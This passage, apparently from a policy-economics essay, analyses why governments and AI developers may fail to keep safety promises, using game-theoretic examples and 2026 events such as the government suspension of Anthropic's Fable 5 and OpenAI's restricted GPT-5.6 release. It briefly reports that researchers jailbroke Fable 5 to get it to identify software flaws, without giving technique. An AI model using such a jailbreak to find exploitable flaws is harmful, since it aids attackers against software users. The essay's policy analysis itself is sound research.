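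Sacks concluded that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." But an overseer that tests models before release would not stop progress. The relevant loss is whatever investment its rules would deter, which none of these estimates measures. If rules had cut AI's contribution to first-quarter growth by a tenth, growth would have been about 0.07 percentage points lower. For comparison, the bureau's first and second estimates of quarterly growth have differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points since 1999.

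Politicians still respond to the headline figure. The bureau published its 3.4% estimate on 29 October, five days before the midterm elections. On his way to a rally in South Carolina, Trump told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well" (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). When the figure rose to 4.3% after the election, he called the earlier one "fake" and demanded an investigation (EconoTimes, *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%*, 2026). He offered no evidence of manipulation, but he evidently thought a better number before the vote would have been useful.

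Voters may notice the growth less than elected officials do. Unlike surprise inflation, the AI boom has created few jobs outside construction, and most of the construction jobs are temporary. Bove reports that the US economy added only 156,000 jobs in 2025. Rainey adds that housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres squeezed out home building.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a broader case that leniency is hard to resist. He argues that nuclear restraint required most countries to give up a bomb, whereas restraint on AI would require people to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, which are arriving now. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all object, so he thinks sustained restraint is probably impossible in domestic politics.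 His argument is persuasive about a halt to AI development but much less so about safety checks, because a patient can want a faster diagnosis and still want someone to test the most capable models before their release.

### Rules that governments blocked, softened or postponed

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress had just failed again to pass a moratorium on state AI laws when Trump signed it. Attempts to override those laws had drawn criticism from both parties, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the department has since intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on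 discrimination by algorithms.

The administration's stated reason was that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and slow innovation. This is a real problem, because a developer sells the same model in every state, and conflicting requirements could cost a lot without making anyone safer. Mukunda (2026), who calls for a strong federal regulator in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, also says that rules varying from state to state would be a nightmare for the industry. But Mukunda adds that the argument is credible only if federal rules are good enough to replace the state ones.

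In March 2026 the White House did ask Congress for a national standard. Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* points out that the proposals contained nothing on testing the most capable models and advised against a new federal body to make AI rules. The patchwork can therefore explain only part of the policy.

The rest isn't necessarily short-termism. Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, at the start of his term. A year later, his Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presented deregulation as part of the groundwork for American dominance in AI and compared the technology to the Industrial Revolution. A government that has always thought regulation harmful isn't giving in to temptation by deregulating, and one that fears losing a technological lead may be thinking decades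 ahead, whether or not it is right.

The testing order of 2026 looks more like a response to pressure. The White House had a draft ready to sign that would have given the government early access to powerful new models, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the decision to lobbying by Sacks and by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

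Twelve days later Trump signed a version that Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls nearly identical. The one important change was to how long the government could have a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days. The signed order allows up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

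Trump weakened the draft, but the order he signed was still stricter than his earlier policy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. As Mukunda notes, a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already did voluntary testing. The order added classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Officials seem to have learned since the earlier policy that AI systems can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help, a point stressed in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026).

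The European Union (EU) agreed in 2026 to delay its AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes Europe's general shift from safety towards competitiveness partly to industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. Late standards can justify some delay even if lobbying made it longer. The postponement is also weak evidence about how politicians would treat an AI overseer, because it did not affect the Act's separate safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose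 models.

Britain comes closest to the pattern that critics of politicians describe. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill and still had not introduced it by December 2026. Chatham House writes that the government concentrated instead on attracting US investment. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) points to Labour's AI plan of January 2025, which treated the technology as critical to economic growth, and to a minister's call for "a sense of humility" in dealing with the biggest technology companies.

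Britain may also have had innocent reasons not to legislate. Most frontier developers are American, so a British law would have limited reach, and a bill drafted in 2024 might have become outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation, which makes legislation look less urgent. But a government that finds a rule unworkable would normally look for a workable one. The EU kept its requirements and moved the dates, whereas Britain has not replaced its promised legislation with anything binding. Of the four cases, Britain's is the hardest to explain without a desire to attract investment.

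### Voters who want more regulation

Sacks conceded that voters don't share his enthusiasm. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," he wrote. Mukunda cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI well. Mukunda also cites Johns Hopkins University researchers, who found in 2026 that even Americans who use AI every day and like it want it regulated.

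Mukunda's column gives neither the sample sizes nor the questions, and the wording matters for the Pew figure. People may lack confidence because they expect the government to do too little or because they expect it to meddle. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an earlier survey that asked about this directly. Of 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. If opinion still leans that way, a politician who goes easy on AI is defying voters, whereas one who creates an inflationary boom is usually trying to please them.

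What people tell pollsters about AI may not affect how they vote, but candidates have begun to act as though it does. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Democrats and Republicans had already won local votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth. Kahn found that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation.

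A year later AI was a prominent issue in the midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not seem to decide races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although any bill would still need Trump's signature.

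The election therefore suggests that being soft on AI has become a political risk, but there is little sign that it has cost many politicians their seats. Good growth figures did not save the president's party, though the election involved too many issues to tell how much they helped.

The campaign issues also had little to do with the work of an AI overseer as defined here. Electricity bills and chatbots for children concern where companies build data centres and how they use AI, not whether the most capable models are safe to release. Koonin had written in June that American resistance to AI was overwhelmingly about its use, not development at the frontier. Congress could respond faithfully to these voters by passing several strict laws and still leave the most capable models largely unsupervised.

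Both pulls are visible in Britain, where Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

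Burnham also indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. Burnham may be right that one medium-sized country alone can't do much to bind American companies. But calling for international principles also lets a government look firm on AI while putting off domestic rules that might deter investment.

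### A temptation that can change direction

The government in the inflation example always errs in the same direction, because it always wants output 4% above normal (k = 4). Politicians' errors on AI have no fixed direction. In a quiet year with strong investment, they may want rules that are too lax. After a frightening accident, or before an election in which voters are angry about AI, they may want rules that are too strict.

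Nobody seems to have worked this out formally for AI, but a simple change to the inflation example shows why it matters. Suppose k is 4 in half the years and −4 in the other half, and nobody knows which it will be when they set wages. The government then chooses inflation of 1.33 in one kind of year and −1.33 in the other. People expect zero inflation, which is correct on average. This removes the inflation bias, and with it the original reason for appointing a conservative delegate.

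Whether the swings do harm depends on what causes them. If society's needs change from year to year, the government is right to respond, and a binding promise of zero inflation would raise the loss from 5.33 to 8. If society always wants normal output (k = 0) and the swings come from politicians' moods, the same promise would cut society's loss from 2.67 to zero.

The same distinction applies to AI. When officials discovered that models could find and exploit unknown software flaws, they had a good reason to change policy, and an arrangement that prevented them would have done harm. Protection from political pressure would help when a change follows a burst of lobbying or a week of bad headlines. The overseer should then provide steadiness rather than extra caution. An overseer chosen for caution would correct politicians in lenient years but might add to their overreaction after a scare.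 Mukunda makes the related point that companies can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change every four years.

The two pulls needn't be equally strong. If k were 4 in three years out of four and −4 in the fourth, average inflation would be 1, half the original bias. A cautious overseer would still be useful, though less so than in the standard inflation model. How cautious it should be depends on which way politicians lean on average. The record of 2025 and 2026 is too short and too mixed to show which way that is. Within two weeks in 2026, Trump shelved one testing order and signed a weaker one, while Britain made no progress towards its promised law.

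### Harm that could arrive before the next election

Friedman guessed that the boom from surprise inflation lasts two to five years, which is long enough to carry a government past an election. Anyone who accuses politicians of short-termism on AI makes a similar assumption about timing, that the harm will come after those politicians have left office.

Suppose lax rules bring a gain worth 3 during an official's remaining two years and an expected harm worth 10 at some point. If the harm would come a decade later, an official who cares only about the next two years counts only the gain and prefers lax rules. If half the harm would fall within those two years, the same official weighs a loss of 5 against the gain of 3 and prefers stricter rules, without having become any more far-sighted.

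Some AI developers expect enormous change that soon. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that a minimal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a person, would exist before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis, who sets a higher bar for AGI, expects it within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August of that year. On Legg's forecast, the politicians now in office would probably have to deal with the consequences.

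Developers' estimates of serious harm from AI, however, cover longer periods than their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 2 percentage points would fall before the next US presidential election. That is an appalling risk for a society, but a politician thinking only about re-election might still accept it, because there would be about a 98% chance that extinction would not happen before the vote.

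Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also make its benefits seem closer. If AGI is two years away, so are the growth it might produce and the military advantage of having it first, and a president who worries about America's lead has more reason to avoid slowing developers down. These forecasts therefore weaken the claim that politicians will ignore the dangers of AI because they are remote, but they don't show that politicians will choose caution.

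The June 2026 order is the best evidence that elected officials are more willing to regulate dangers that are close in time. An administration that had opposed almost every other AI rule made an exception for hacking, a danger that could easily arise during its own term. Officials may not make the same exception for dangers that seem likely to arrive later or that show few signs beforehand, and the case for taking decisions away from politicians is stronger for those dangers.

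## Promises a government may break once AI has been built

Time inconsistency, unlike short-termism, requires a promise. Governments make two promises about AI that might be time-inconsistent. They tell the public they will block models that are too dangerous, and they tell investors they will not change the rules once companies have spent their money.

The first promise resembles Kydland and Prescott's 1977 flood plain example, and the second resembles their patent example. The two games here apply these examples to AI oversight, which no published model seems to have done. The numbers in the games are illustrations, not estimates.

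### Blocking a model that already exists

Suppose a government announces that it will block dangerous models. A developer then chooses between building safely, which takes longer, and building fast. A fast model would bring society benefits worth 8 and expected harm of 5. The developer's payoffs are its own profits, so they can't be added to society's.

| What happens | Society gets | Developer gets |
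|---|---|---|
| Developer builds safely | 6 | 6 |
| Developer builds fast, government allows release | 3 | 10 |
| Developer builds fast, government blocks release | 0 | −4 |

A developer that believed the announcement would compare 6 with −4 and build safely. But once the fast model exists, the government can no longer choose the safe one. It gets 3 by allowing the release and 0 by blocking it, so it allows it. The developer foresees this and builds fast, and society ends up with 3 instead of 6. This happens even though the government has counted all of the harm and taken no bribe.

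This game meets the first three parts of the test for time inconsistency but only half of the fourth. Society loses 3 because the promise isn't binding, but the developer gains 4 and would rather keep the promise weak.

The promise also fails only when the harm is between 2 and 8, where the fast model is worse for society than a safe one but better than nothing. If the harm were below 2, society would be better off with the fast model than with the safe one. If it were above 8, the government would be willing to block the model, and the developer would know it. An overseer who weighed harm twice as heavily as society does would count a harm of 5 as 10 and block the release. The developer will build safely even if it isn't sure the release would be blocked, as long as it thinks the chance is above two in seven, or about 29%.

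Real governments can also hold a model back until its developer repairs it. Suppose society gets 5 from the repaired model and the developer, having lost time, also gets 5. The government prefers 5 to 3, so its threat to hold the model back is believable, and the developer builds safely from the start to get 6 instead of 5. The flood-plain problem therefore depends on safety being hard to add later. A developer can quickly add a filter that stops a model from answering certain requests, but may find it much harder to remove a flaw that arose in training and that nobody knows how to detect.

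The closest equivalent to a ban on building on the flood plain would be a rule that applies before or during training, while the developer can still choose the safe model. The American testing scheme of June 2026 instead gives the government access to a new model shortly before release, when the developer has little of that choice left.

### How much money depends on a yes

A few houses on a flood plain would not force anyone to build a levee, but a town might. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. The company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

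Much of the wider build-out is financed by debt. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026), which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. A government that shut down a large developer's main product might therefore also hurt lenders, chipmakers and builders, and the game leaves out those losses.

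But these sums depend on the whole AI business, and an overseer would usually decide about one model. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models for 19 days in June 2026 and still made an operating profit that quarter, so a short block on one model is affordable. The money becomes a serious obstacle if an overseer wants to stop frontier releases for many months, or to stop several developers at once.

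Developers would borrow even more freely if they expected a government rescue. In November 2025 the finance chief of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that the government might backstop the company's borrowing. Sacks, still Trump's adviser, then wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that America had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. That makes sense if one company fails because of its own mistakes. But if all five had borrowed against the same forecasts and got into trouble together, his promise would be less credible, more like the officials' vow not to help flood victims.

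The government may also come to own part of an AI developer, in which case it would lose money by blocking that developer's models. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in July 2026 that talks about a possible government equity stake were continuing.

### A data centre that nobody builds

The second game concerns the promise to keep rules stable. A company can build a data centre for 10 and earn 15 from it. Once the centre is built, the government introduces a levy that takes 8 of the 15. The company keeps 7, which is less than it spent, but it still does better by running the centre than by closing it. The levy appears to do no damage, since the centre operates as before and the public gains 8.

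A company that expects the levy will not build, because it would keep only 7 from a project that costs 10. The country loses a project worth 5 more than its cost, and the government collects nothing. This game meets all four parts of the test, because both sides would gain from a suitable binding promise. If the government could commit to taking only 3, the public would get 3 and the company would make a profit of 2. Stable rules can therefore be demanding, as long as companies know the demands before they invest. Companies can also tolerate some uncertainty. In this example, they will build unless they think the chance of the levy is above five in eight.

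Economists know this problem best from utilities. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). Telephone networks were vulnerable to hold-up because their owners could not move the cables and almost every voter paid a phone bill. Levy and Spiller found that private investors needed three protections: limits on what the regulator could decide, obstacles to changing those limits, and a body, usually the courts, that would enforce both. Jamaica provided them through a licence that guaranteed the phone company a return of 17.5% to 20% on its shareholders' money.

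Levy and Spiller's findings suggest that independence alone may not reassure AI investors. An independent regulator with wide discretion, like a government, can impose worse terms on a company after it has invested. Where political institutions were weak, Levy and Spiller thought a rigid contract could work better than a flexible agency.

Data centres share some of the features that made telephone networks vulnerable. They can't move, and voters blame them for higher electricity bills. But the chips inside them lose much of their value within a few years, so a government has less time to exploit the investment than it had with copper cables.

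Fear of hold-up has not stopped construction so far. AI investment helped to drive American growth in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the government had twice restricted new models without warning. Companies may think further restrictions are unlikely, or expect returns large enough to cover the losses. They might have built even more under stable rules, but nobody can observe what they would have built.

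### The government switches off Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

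The department relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. These let it impose a licence requirement on a single company without notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The larger doubt is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. The user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival who collects enough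 of a model's answers can use them to train a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of software. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that got the model to identify flaws in software. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and other companies' public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its later account, reports tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic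 ran the tests itself, but they are specific enough for outsiders to repeat.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the jailbreak. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Mythos 5 at first returned only for American organisations the government had approved.

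The next case was OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to about 20 partners that the government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, the commerce and treasury secretaries took part in the talks, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" along the way (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

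Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the government had done. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI had needed no permission and received none, because Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The title of Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) fits Lutnick's account better.

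Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the economic case against the restrictions. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. If that period lasts six months, the Fable 5 suspension used up about a tenth of it. He also argues that data centre owners expect to sell AI services to the whole world and would not spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved companies. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had just hired Ball, so his employer stood to gain if the government listened. But he had made similar complaints before the Fable 5 order. When the White House intervened over an earlier Mythos model, he called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (quoted in Transformer's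 *Government control of AI has begun*).

### Which promise did the government break?

By the first game's logic, the government would have let Fable 5 stay on sale. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials instead blocked the model when it was already in use, after failing to persuade Anthropic to delay its release. So at least one government was willing to block a model after it had been built.

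The refusal deprived customers of much less than the full benefit of frontier AI, though, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. The motive is also uncertain. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to blacklist it, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The law firm Steptoe quotes Ball as saying he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". If officials acted out of dislike, a developer they favour could still expect to get its fast model approved. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later makes a general policy more likely. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes an Axios report in which a source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

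The end of the Fable 5 episode is harder to interpret. The government may have lifted the controls because the new filter solved the problem, which would be an example of the repair option. But Rozenshtein observed at the time that officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This is the temptation in the first game, and even a government that had just blocked a model faced it.

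The evidence on the second promise is more direct. Ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any power to require licences, his Commerce Department required one for a model that Anthropic had already trained and released. This broke an assurance, but it wasn't a typical hold-up, because the government acted on a reported danger and didn't take a share of the profits. The staff time and computing power that Anthropic promised are small compared with a levy that takes more than half of a project's return.

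### Two kinds of overseer

The first game requires a strict overseer, who will block a model that the government would be tempted to allow, while the second requires a predictable one, who will not change the terms after companies have invested. An overseer can have either quality without the other. One who always approved models would be predictable but would do nothing about dangerous ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department was strict, but developers had no published standard for predicting what it would block.

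Strictness without predictability doesn't solve even the first problem. Suppose an overseer blocks half of all models, regardless of how carefully they were built, and a developer loses 4 from any blocked model. Building safely is then worth 1 on average and building fast 3, so the developer still builds fast. It will build safely only if safe models have a clearly better chance of approval than dangerous ones. Strictness and predictability therefore conflict less than they seem to. A demanding standard, published before training starts and applied to everyone, would help with both promises.

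Anthropic said much the same when it lost Fable 5. In its statement, the company supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that the power comes from a statute with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic had reason to prefer a slower process, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, along with safeguards against political favouritism.

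The administration also came to see a need for more certainty. By mid-July it was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal linked to companies' complaints about improvised restrictions. Officials sped up the work after a new Chinese model set off a fall in AI shares. Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that legislation is essential to make its rules binding.

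### A handful of developers instead of millions of workers

No single worker or employer can change a country's inflation policy by agreeing to a different wage. A frontier developer, however, knows that its own decision may determine what the government does next, which changes both games.

King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, showed that whether the government's lack of commitment does harm on the flood plain depends on how many people might live there. If there is only one potential resident, it does no harm, because that person knows that moving in will lead to a dam they will have to pay for, and so stays away. With many potential residents, each takes the others' choices as given, and there are two possible outcomes. If everyone expects the plain to stay empty, nobody moves in. If everyone expects a crowd, they all move in, the government builds the dam, and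 everyone is worse off.

A field with few developers would still have the problem. King's single resident pays for the dam, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its developer, so even a lone developer would build fast.

King's two outcomes can reappear with several developers. Suppose there are five, and only one builds fast. Its customers can switch to a safe competitor, so blocking its model might sacrifice benefits of 2 to society and prevent harm of 5. The government blocks it, and the developer would have done better by building safely. Now suppose all five build fast. Blocking one model would send its customers to four equally dangerous ones, and blocking all five would give up a benefit of 8 per model to avoid harm of 5. The government therefore allows them all. Each developer does best by building fast if the others do and safely if they don't.

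Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, saying that competitors' models could do what Fable 5 had done and that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. If it was right about the competitors, blocking Fable 5 alone achieved little. But the same argument would also protect an industry in which every company had cut corners. King's residents would agree to stay off the plain if they could all talk to one another, whereas five developers facing these payoffs would prefer to build fast together. Five companies can also work out what the others are doing much more easily than a million households can.

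Having few developers helps more in the second game. A large developer that cancels a project is hard to miss, so a government that breaks its word soon suffers for it. The government can also sign a contract with each company, as Jamaica did with its phone company, but companies can then negotiate private deals on different terms. Thomas notes that both of the 2026 restrictions ended through informal negotiations, which left other developers with little idea of what terms they would get.

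### Reputation without a second chance

A government that faces the first game repeatedly might solve it without a new institution. Blocking one fast model lowers society's payoff by 3. If this convinces developers that the government is serious, society gets 6 instead of 3 from each later model, so one later model makes up for the loss. Developers release frontier models every few months, so a government has more chances to show it is serious than it would with an annual inflation figure. OpenAI's conduct in June fits this account. Anthropic had reportedly refused to delay its release. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it agreed to a limited release. It might have cooperated anyway, since it had been discussing its plans with the government.

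Reputation helps much less when a model is unusually important. If a model would bring benefits of 80 and expected harm of 50, the government would give up 30 by blocking it, a loss that would take ten ordinary models to make up. A developer could watch a government block several minor models and still reasonably expect it to allow this one.

The public may also be unable to tell whether the government is keeping its promise. Statistics offices publish inflation every month, but expected harm is harder to observe. An expected harm of 5 could be a 1% chance of a disaster that does 500 units of harm. A government that approved ten such models would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and its record would then look the same as a careful government's.

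A country might not be able to learn from an AI disaster and move past it. In Barro and Gordon's model, the prospect of a year of lost trust restrains a government only if it expects to need trust afterwards. After a severe enough catastrophe, it would have much bigger problems than whether developers believe its next announcement.

### The value of waiting to find out

Binding promises are most useful when a government already knows what it will want to do. Nobody yet knows how harmful future AI models will be, and a government bound by its earlier promises can't make full use of what it learns.

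In the first game, for example, suppose a fast model's average harm is still 5, but there is a 90% chance that the harm is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 41. If tests reveal the harm before release, a flexible government allows the less harmful models, for a gain of 7, and blocks the dangerous ones, so society gets 6.3 on average. A binding promise to block every fast model would make developers build safely and give society 6. Flexibility is now slightly better than commitment, although the average harm hasn't changed. If the harm shows up only after release, and nobody can withdraw the model, flexibility gives society 3 on average, half of what the binding promise gives.

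In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine how fast society should adopt a technology whose dangers it is still discovering. In their model, a disaster may reveal that the technology is harmful after some industries can no longer easily give it up. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

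Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) because he assumes that harms become visible only when people use AI. Slow adoption then also delays the discovery of those harms. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman could both be right, because Gans's argument is stronger for models that a developer can withdraw and Acemoglu and Lensman's is stronger for models that it can't. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw them. Neither argument supports fixing one safety standard for many years.

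Investors have reason to worry about this flexibility, because a government that wants to hold up a company can always say it has discovered a new danger. One compromise is for the government to promise in advance how the rules will respond to evidence. For example, it could commit to withdrawing any model that gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, and to leaving the others on sale. Someone would still have to judge the evidence. In June 2026, Sacks described a usable cyberweapon and Anthropic described a few minor flaws, though both were talking about the same jailbreak. Anthropic later observed that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It proposed to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have a commercial interest in where the standard is set.

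## Safety promises that AI companies have kept and broken

Companies also make promises about dangerous AI. Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, are arguably more prone to time inconsistency than any government. A developer has to decide whether to keep its promise just when it has paid for the training, the model is nearly ready to sell, and competitors are about to release something similar.

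### What a promise to stop is worth

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of what it will do if its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's central promise was that if a model became able to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company would put stronger safeguards in place, and would pause development if it couldn't.

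An example with invented numbers shows why a promise not to release dangerous models is easier to make than to keep. A developer spends 10 on training a model that will earn 18 if released. There is a 20% chance that the model turns out to be dangerous, and releasing it would then cost the company 12 in lawsuits and lost reputation. A developer that releases every model it trains makes 5.6 on average, while one that withholds dangerous models makes 4.4. But suppose that promising to withhold them also brings goodwill worth 2, because safety-minded researchers join the company, customers sign up and legislators hold off on regulation. The average then rises to 6.4, so the promise is worth making.

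If the model then turns out to be dangerous, the company has already spent the 10, and the researchers, customers and legislators have already acted. Stopping would earn nothing more, while releasing the model would earn 18 − 12 = 6. Even if breaking its word lost the company all the goodwill, it would still do better by releasing the model. People who foresee this offer no goodwill, and the company is back to 5.6.

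A close competitor makes the temptation stronger. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, much of the harm will happen anyway, so the developer might expect to bear only 4 of the 12. Even if competition cuts its revenue from 18 to 14, the developer gains 10 by releasing the model.

Companies also abandon promises for other reasons. A developer may learn that a safeguard is impossible to build, or that competitors won't do what it had hoped. If it would not have made the promise knowing this, the promise was a mistake, and a stronger commitment would have made the mistake more harmful. Time inconsistency applies only when the promise was worth making and the company still wants to escape it later.

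### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic kept the first demanding part of its promise. In May 2025 it gave some models stronger protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't certain the models were dangerous enough to require them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The company cited a report by the research organisation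 RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

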